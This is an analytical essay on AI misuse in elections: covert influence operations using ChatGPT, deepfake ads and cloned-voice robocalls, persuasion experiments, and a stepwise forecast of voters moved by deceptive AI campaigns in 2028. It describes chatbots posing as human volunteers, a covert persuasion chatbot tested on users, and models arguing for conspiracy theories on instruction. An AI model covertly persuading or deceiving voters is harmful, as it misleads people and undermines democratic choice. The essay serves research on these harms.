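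Both operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, drew more attention. The Russian one ran the Social Research Center, which employed people in Latin America. They apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for, and much of what the center published seems to have been their own work, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Even if the research was entirely accurate, the center would still have deceived people about who was behind it. The operators also used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents.

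Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that this was the first disrupted operation OpenAI had rated Category Five. But in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to make campaign material. They mainly used them to write internal reports, as American consultants do, so AI contributed little to the center's reach.

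The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and became more active after the US-Iran war began in 2026 (The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026)). AI probably helped them more directly, since they had to send editors clean English. OpenAI found that the October operations seemed to reach more people by placing stories in established media than through fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Some of the claimed successes, including a response from a member of the European Parliament, come from the operators' reports to their superiors, whom they had reason to impress.

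AI-generated material can reach a huge audience without a newspaper's help. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* describes 26 channels that mixed real news with invented events, such as the destruction of a Ukrainian port, and did not disclose their use of AI. DFRLab, a research group that studies disinformation, did not attribute the channels to any state, and advertising money is a plausible motive. The view total overstates the reach of the AI videos because it covers each channel's whole history, some channels are years older than their AI videos, and one channel accounts for more than half of the views. Still, YouTube's recommendations had given some of these videos millions of views.

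### What company reports leave out

OpenAI can report only the covert operations its staff catch on its own systems. Suppose 100 operations are under way, 40 use ChatGPT, and OpenAI finds a quarter of those. The public then learns of ten. If OpenAI reports 20 the next year, the reason could be more operations, wider use of ChatGPT among them, or better detection.

One case in the February 2026 report shows how much of a covert campaign can happen outside OpenAI's view. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later returned for help editing status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The status reports described a much larger effort, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on the operators' own machines.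 OpenAI would not have known about this larger effort if the user had edited the reports elsewhere.

Other users combine or switch products. A returning Russian operation had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed meant for other companies' video models, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Open campaigns switch products too. After OpenAI suspended Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign chatbot, it came back with a different supplier.

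Careless operators are probably easier to catch, so the published cases may make covert campaigns look less effective than they are. In GZERO Media's *Generative influence*, Georgetown University researcher Josh Goldstein warned against reading too much into OpenAI's first report. OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish. Its June report concerned attacks on data centers and on OpenAI itself, so the company had a commercial interest in presenting them as foreign propaganda. The report's finding that the attacks drew almost no attention is easier to trust, because a higher rating would have made a more alarming story.

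### From release to repeated misuse

The table measures each lag from when anyone could get a working version of the tool. Earlier misuse may have gone unnoticed, and finding it could only shorten the lags.

| Ability | General release | Early documented misuse | Lag | Repeated misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent text | November 2022 | September 2023, DC Weekly | 10 months | By May 2024, in several covert operations |
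| Cloned voice in calls to voters | January 2023 | January 2024, New Hampshire | 12 months | Not in the 2024 US elections |
| Lifelike video in campaign ads | About late 2024 | November 2025, Collins's ad | About 12 months | By spring 2026 |

The starting dates are debatable. DC Weekly accidentally published a note that named GPT-3, an older model that OpenAI opened to developers in November 2021. Counting from then makes the first lag 22 months. The voice lag would be much shorter if it included recordings posted online. A fake recording of Paul Vallas, a candidate for mayor of Chicago, circulated in February 2023, about a month after ElevenLabs released its voice-cloning tool.

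Misuse did not clearly begin sooner than open use. Deceivers and honest campaigns mostly buy the same products at the same time. Consultants could try ChatGPT on the day it came out, and the AI phone canvasser Ashley was openly calling voters in 2023, before Kramer's robocall.

Covert operations and US campaigns work on different schedules. Most US campaigns close after each election, but DC Weekly switched to AI in a year with no federal election, and the operation behind it had several similar sites running within months of the site's exposure.

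Misuse also spread unevenly. AI text suited operations that already published in bulk, and deepfake ads, which broke no federal rule, suited sponsors who wanted attention. Robocalls using a stolen identity were riskier because they pass through companies that keep records, and the FCC's ban on AI voices soon added to the legal risk.

### How much of the deception needed AI

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide (Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*). They found no intent to deceive in 39. Candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they were apparently just trying to improve their material. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages that an AI clone of his voice read out,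 and he told voters what he was doing.

For each of the other 39 cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that producing the same deception without AI, for example by hiring a photo editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes," made by ordinary editing or staging, were seven times as common as AI-made ones in the US election. AI accounted for about 6 percent of the more than 1,000 falsehoods in that collection, according to Gizmodo.

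The reviewers made the cost estimates themselves, and before the elections they had predicted that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation. Seventy-eight cases is also very few for a year of elections worldwide, so the database must have missed many, especially those that fooled people. The German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, listed 133 over a slightly longer period. But the broader finding fits other evidence, such as the millions of fake net neutrality comments produced in 2017 without generative AI.

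It may fit the video ads of 2026 less well. Adrian Shelley of the advocacy group Public Citizen told Tuquero that faking such scenes once took "a full movie studio," and few candidates would have gone to the trouble. That is an exaggeration, since a small crew could film a lookalike as a street preacher. But a few hundred dollars would hardly cover a convincing imitation of Talarico, and certainly not six different ads in several days.

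The reviewers suggest that Kramer could have hired a voice impersonator for the New Hampshire call. He paid $150 for the clone, so using AI saved him little or no money. It did save him time, because he had the finished recording by 10:15 on a Saturday morning and the calls were due to go out the next evening.

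## What adoption history implies for forecasts of misuse

People have been forecasting AI persuasion since at least 2020, and two federal elections with generative AI now provide enough evidence to check those forecasts.

### How earlier forecasts did

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo described six kinds of persuasion tool in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, an essay he labeled speculation. They included chatbots, which he thought "might become actually good," and "coaches" that advise someone on how to win over a particular person. He expected the tools to improve slowly and defenses to improve too, so public reasoning would get somewhat worse but not collapse.

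Kokotajlo was about right on how slowly campaigns would take up AI conversations, but he underestimated how capable the AI would be. Six years after his forecast, chatbots out-argued champion debaters in text conversations. He also guessed that AI would gain its edge by learning which arguments work on which kinds of people. In experiments so far, tailoring arguments has made them only slightly more persuasive, while including facts has helped a lot, though the systems tested hadn't learned from millions of real conversations as he imagined.

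In 2021 another AI researcher, Beth Barnes, thought highly persuasive AI might be possible within five to ten years and would then take several more to spread. Barnes doubted that a short exchange with an untrusted source would change how people act, and worried more about AI companions and assistants that people talk to for months. AI that is persuasive in short conversations arrived a little ahead of that schedule. The forecast of slow spread has held up so far for AI that talks to voters, which campaigns were still mostly trying out in 2026. Consultants adopted AI for office work much faster, but Barnes's forecast didn't cover that use.

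The warnings before the 2024 elections were much more alarming. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, quote predictions of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and of a year when "elections get screwed up." They also cite a large survey in which 79 percent of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI manipulating public opinion on a large scale. Taken at face value, the predictions for 2024 failed, but such warnings are hard to score because they don't include a probability or a standard for judging them wrong.

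### The case that the fears were overblown

Simon and Altay argue that mass persuasion is difficult with any tool. Voters have far more to read and watch than they have time for, so most messages never reach their intended audience. Campaigns had made little use of AI to target individuals, and it hadn't worked especially well. Party loyalty and personal circumstances usually outweigh anything a voter sees online, and people are choosy about whom they trust.

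The skeptics' best evidence predates ChatGPT. A 2017 review of 40 field experiments found that, on average, campaign contact and advertising had no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. When researchers removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, they detected no change in turnout or in views of the candidates. An eight-month ad campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters changed turnout only slightly. Simon doubted the warnings in 2023, before the elections, so he wasn't relying on hindsight.

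The argument is mostly about how much effect AI has on elections, and 2024 was a poor test of that. Researchers found almost no spending on AI-made ads in that cycle, and a tool that hardly anyone uses can't change an election result, however well it works. The older experiments are a better reason to doubt AI's effect, particularly because some of them tested personal contact, the closest thing in campaigning to a chatbot conversation.

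### Did the trouble arrive one cycle late?

The 2024 warnings about how AI would be used would have been partly right if they had been made about 2026. Prominent sponsors did run deepfake ads in that campaign, and spending on AI-made ads rose to $187 million, according to Deck. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (June 2026) predicted that the midterms would be the first elections in which deepfakes played a significant role. But the warnings would still have been wrong that AI would dominate the campaign, since AI-made ads accounted for less than 3 percent of ad spending.

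The evidence on AI's effect on voters looks much more like the evidence from 2024. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported that, after heavy losses, Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning to use the technology. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his Senate race in Texas.

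In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Republicans, who bought about 90 percent of the AI ads, should have beaten their polls if the ads worked. Instead, polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is good evidence against a large effect but almost none against a small one. If AI ads worked as well as ordinary campaign ads seem to, they would have moved fewer than one viewer in 100, which is too small an effect to detect given a four-point polling error. Republicans might also have lost by more without the ads.

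AI texting did poorly because few voters engaged with it. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7 percent of targeted voters replied to the chatbot and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 17 to 34 people for every 10,000 targeted.

Simon has since changed his emphasis. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he accepts that AI can change minds but calls this the "easy" part and says getting people's attention is harder. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch thinks AI probably doesn't beat professionals outside the laboratory yet, but warns that its persuasive ability is unusually hard to measure. Linch also counts building relationships and capturing attention as persuasion, and a 14-minute text conversation reveals little about either.

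### Eight weeks with a covert chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) distinguishes especially clearly between using AI to persuade people and changing their views. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group had a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

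| Treatment | Shift in standard deviations | Shift on a two-option policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

(A standard deviation measures how widely people's views are spread.)

People rarely ask a chatbot about economic policy, so the covert version probably had few chances to argue, even though everyone in the covert group would have been counted as exposed to AI persuasion for two months. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments likely overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

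The result is also relevant to Barnes's worry about assistants that people use for months, though eight weeks is too short to test a close attachment to an AI companion. A chatbot that kept raising politics unprompted might persuade more people, but users would also be more likely to notice. A small effect can add up if one company or government controls the chatbot. If 10 million voters used it and the one-point estimate held, about 100,000 of them would change their answer on that policy.

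### A forecast in steps

To keep use and effect apart, a forecaster can estimate each step separately and multiply:

expected voters moved = N × A × U × W × (1 − D) × E

- N is the number of organizations of a given type.
- A is the chance that the capability goes on sale early enough for them to plan around it.
- U is the chance that one of them uses it by the election, if it is on sale.
- W is the share of those users who deceive people with it.
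- D is the chance that someone exposes the deception before it can work.
- E is the number of voters that each undetected deception moves.

Leaving out E gives the expected number of organizations that deceive voters and get away with it, which forecasts only use. Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. E can be divided the same way, as the number of people contacted, times the share who have a conversation, times the share of those who change their minds.

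The last share must count only people who are still persuaded on election day. Most of the opinion shift in the debater experiments had disappeared months later, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

### An illustration for 2028

A forecaster might ask how many voters congressional campaigns will influence in 2028 with chatbots that pose as human volunteers in text messages. The numbers below illustrate the method, but several are guesses, so the result is not a reliable prediction.

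The chatbots are already on sale, so A is 1. For U, the example assumes that 3 percent of congressional campaigns used AI texting in 2026. Nobody has counted these campaigns, but the texting company Convos had about 50 client campaigns that July, some of which may not have been for Congress. If use grew for two years as fast as House candidates' use of websites did, the share would reach 6 percent. It would reach 14 percent at the rate for Senate candidates' websites and 35 percent at the rate for Facebook.

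Even the fastest of these falls short of half, so the 31 percent base rate for majority use by 2028 looks too high in this case. That rate covers the five years from the first AI phone canvasser, and more than three of those years have passed with little uptake.

| Term | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, major-party campaigns | 900 | 900 | 900 | About 470 seats, most with two nominees |
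| A, on sale in time | 1 | 1 | 1 | Already on sale |
| U, use AI texting | 6% | 14% | 35% | Speeds of older tools |
| W, pose as human | 5% | 10% | 20% | Guess, informed by consultants' views on undisclosed AI |
| 1 − D, not exposed in time | 20% | 40% | 80% | Guess |
| Voters texted per campaign | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | Guess |
| Share who have a conversation | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | Reported reply rates |
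| Share of those won over | 1% | 3% | 9% | Guess, below most results on policy issues |
| **Campaigns that deceive undetected** | **0.5** | **5** | **50** | |
| **Voters moved in total** | **1** | **150** | **18,000** | |

In the middle case, five campaigns move about 30 voters each, enough to decide only the very closest race. In the high case, 50 campaigns move 360 voters each, which could decide an occasional House seat.

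The total counts all voters moved by deceptive campaigns, including any who would have been persuaded without the deception. In experiments, chatbots haven't been less persuasive when they admitted to being AI, so honest versions of these campaigns might have won over nearly as many people.

The example leaves out outside groups, covert operators and the presidential race, any of which could matter more than 900 congressional campaigns.

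### Why the terms are not independent

The forecast's uncertainty depends heavily on how its uncertain terms are related. The range from 1 to 18,000 voters comes from setting every term low at once or high at once. If the terms were independent, and each term's range had a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, the 90 percent range for the total would shrink to roughly 20 to 1,100 voters, because a low value for one term would often be offset by a high value for another. (On a logarithmic scale, the combined width is the square root of the sum of the squared widths.)

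Campaigns that are willing to deceive are probably more likely than others to use AI tools. Suppose that 20 percent of 1,000 campaigns use AI texting and 10 percent are willing to deceive. If use and willingness are unrelated, 20 campaigns both use the tool and are willing to deceive. If willing campaigns are twice as likely as the others to use it, the number is about 36. The formula accounts for this difference only if W is measured among campaigns that use the tool, but surveys usually ask users and non-users alike.

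A campaign that texts 200,000 people is more likely than a smaller one to text a reporter, an opponent's volunteer or someone who posts the conversation online. Wider reach therefore tends to raise the chance of exposure, which makes the most extreme totals less likely. Fear of exposure may also deter some campaigns from deceiving anyone.

Detection can also weaken a message's effect on people who still receive it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), disclosing that a chatbot intended to persuade people reduced its persuasiveness on all 60 British policy issues tested, by an estimated two points or more on each. A label had only a small effect. The researchers chose issues on which AI had been especially persuasive, so the reduction could be smaller on others. But if news coverage leads voters to suspect a hidden purpose, exposing one campaign's chatbot could make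 other groups' chatbots less persuasive too.

### Quiet elections and first cases

An election without much misuse is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Of the eight older tools in the base rate, only radio, television and Facebook were in wide use within two years. Suppose a forecaster gives a new deceptive technique an even chance of ever catching on, and expects it to follow that record if it does. An election two years after its release would then be quiet five times out of eight even for a technique that was going to spread. Seeing one quiet election should lower the forecaster's estimate only from 50 percent to:

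(0.5 × 0.625) ÷ (0.5 × 0.625 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.38

This is one reason the low level of misuse in 2024 was a poor guide to the deepfake ads of 2026. Similarly, the fact that AI texting saw little misuse in 2026 may not tell us much about later years.

First cases mislead in the other direction. Nobody is known to have repeated the fake Biden call in the 2024 elections, but Mike Collins's deepfake ad had several imitators within about six months. At first, each was a single case. The number of deceptions that one known case implies depends on the share that investigators catch. One known case suggests there was about one deception if they catch nine in ten, but about ten if they catch one in ten.

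### Late releases and early movers

It would be a mistake to judge a capability released in September 2028 by its first election. Most campaigns fix their plans before the autumn, so its U could be close to zero that year and large in 2030.

A person acting alone doesn't face the same delay. Steve Kramer's fake Biden call went from script to voters' phones in less than two days. Covert operators with permanent staff can also switch tools mid-campaign. A forecast for a late release should therefore give these actors their own values of U, even if the value for ordinary campaigns is close to zero.

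### Hiding among honest users

As honest use of AI grows, signs of AI become less useful for finding deception. For example, investigators might find 20 AI-made campaign videos in one election, 10 of them deceptive. They can easily check all 20, and half the checks find deception. Two elections later, there might be 1,000 AI videos, 50 of them deceptive. The number of deceptive videos has increased fivefold, but only one check in 20 finds one, and a small team may not be able to check every video.

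Missing labels don't help investigators much in spotting misuse, because most AI ads already run without one. Investigators would have to compare what each ad shows with what happened, which takes longer than looking for visual errors such as malformed hands.

D may therefore fall as U rises. Forecasters who apply detection rates from 2024, when an AI voice on the phone was itself suspicious, will probably overestimate how many deceptions will be detected.

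### What would move a forecast

The most useful indicators each bear on one term of the product. Some are more useful than they first appear, and others less.

Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, reported that data that AI companies gathered during the 2026 campaign would help them aim future ads at very specific audiences. More precise targeting might increase use, since campaigns like to buy it, but it is a weaker reason to expect a larger effect, because tailoring has added little in experiments.

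Refusals by AI models could reduce W or U. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. Several leading models raised belief substantially when told to argue for the theory. An instruction to use only accurate information greatly weakened that effect, and later corrections reversed it. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies. But a deceiver needs only one capable model that complies, so the most permissive capable model matters more than the average one.

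Laws could affect how willing groups are to misuse AI and how often misuse is detected. More than 30 states already regulate AI-generated media in political ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), so another state disclosure law would probably change little. It would matter more if the Federal Communications Commission allowed AI-voiced political calls without consent, because that would remove the main legal obstacle to a technique that campaigns have mostly avoided.

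| Indicator | Latest value | Term affected | What would raise the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made ads' share of ad spending | Under 3% in 2026 | U | A much higher share in the 2028 primaries |
| Campaigns using AI texting | About 50 clients at one vendor, July 2026 | U | Large established vendors start offering it |
| Consultants who accept undisclosed AI audio of a real quotation | 14% in March 2026 | W | A rise too large to be chance |
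| Leading models' refusals to mislead | Mixed, according to Costello and colleagues | U and W | Capable models that comply reliably |
| Federal rule on AI-voiced calls | Consent required, petition pending in September 2026 | U | The commission grants the petition |
| Voters who reply to AI texts | About 1 to 2% | E | Replies from 5% or more |
| Effect of AI conversations on real votes | Not established | E | A field experiment that finds a lasting shift |

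The last two rows matter most. Reply rates are so low that they could conceivably rise fivefold, but chatbots have much less room to become five times as persuasive once a conversation starts.

Any of these indicators can become a forecasting question if someone fixes the measure and the date in advance. One example is whether the Wesleyan Media Project will attribute more than 10 percent of 2028 election ad spending to AI-made ads. If the share grows from its 2026 level as fast as House candidates adopted websites, it will reach about 5 percent. If it grows as fast as Senate candidates adopted them, it will reach about 12 percent. The share hardly grew in the last two months of the 2026 campaign, so a reasonable starting estimate is a little under an even chance. The question would also need a strict definition of an AI-made ad, because by 2028 ordinary editing software may add some AI to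 nearly every television ad, and a loose definition would then produce a yes unrelated to deepfakes.
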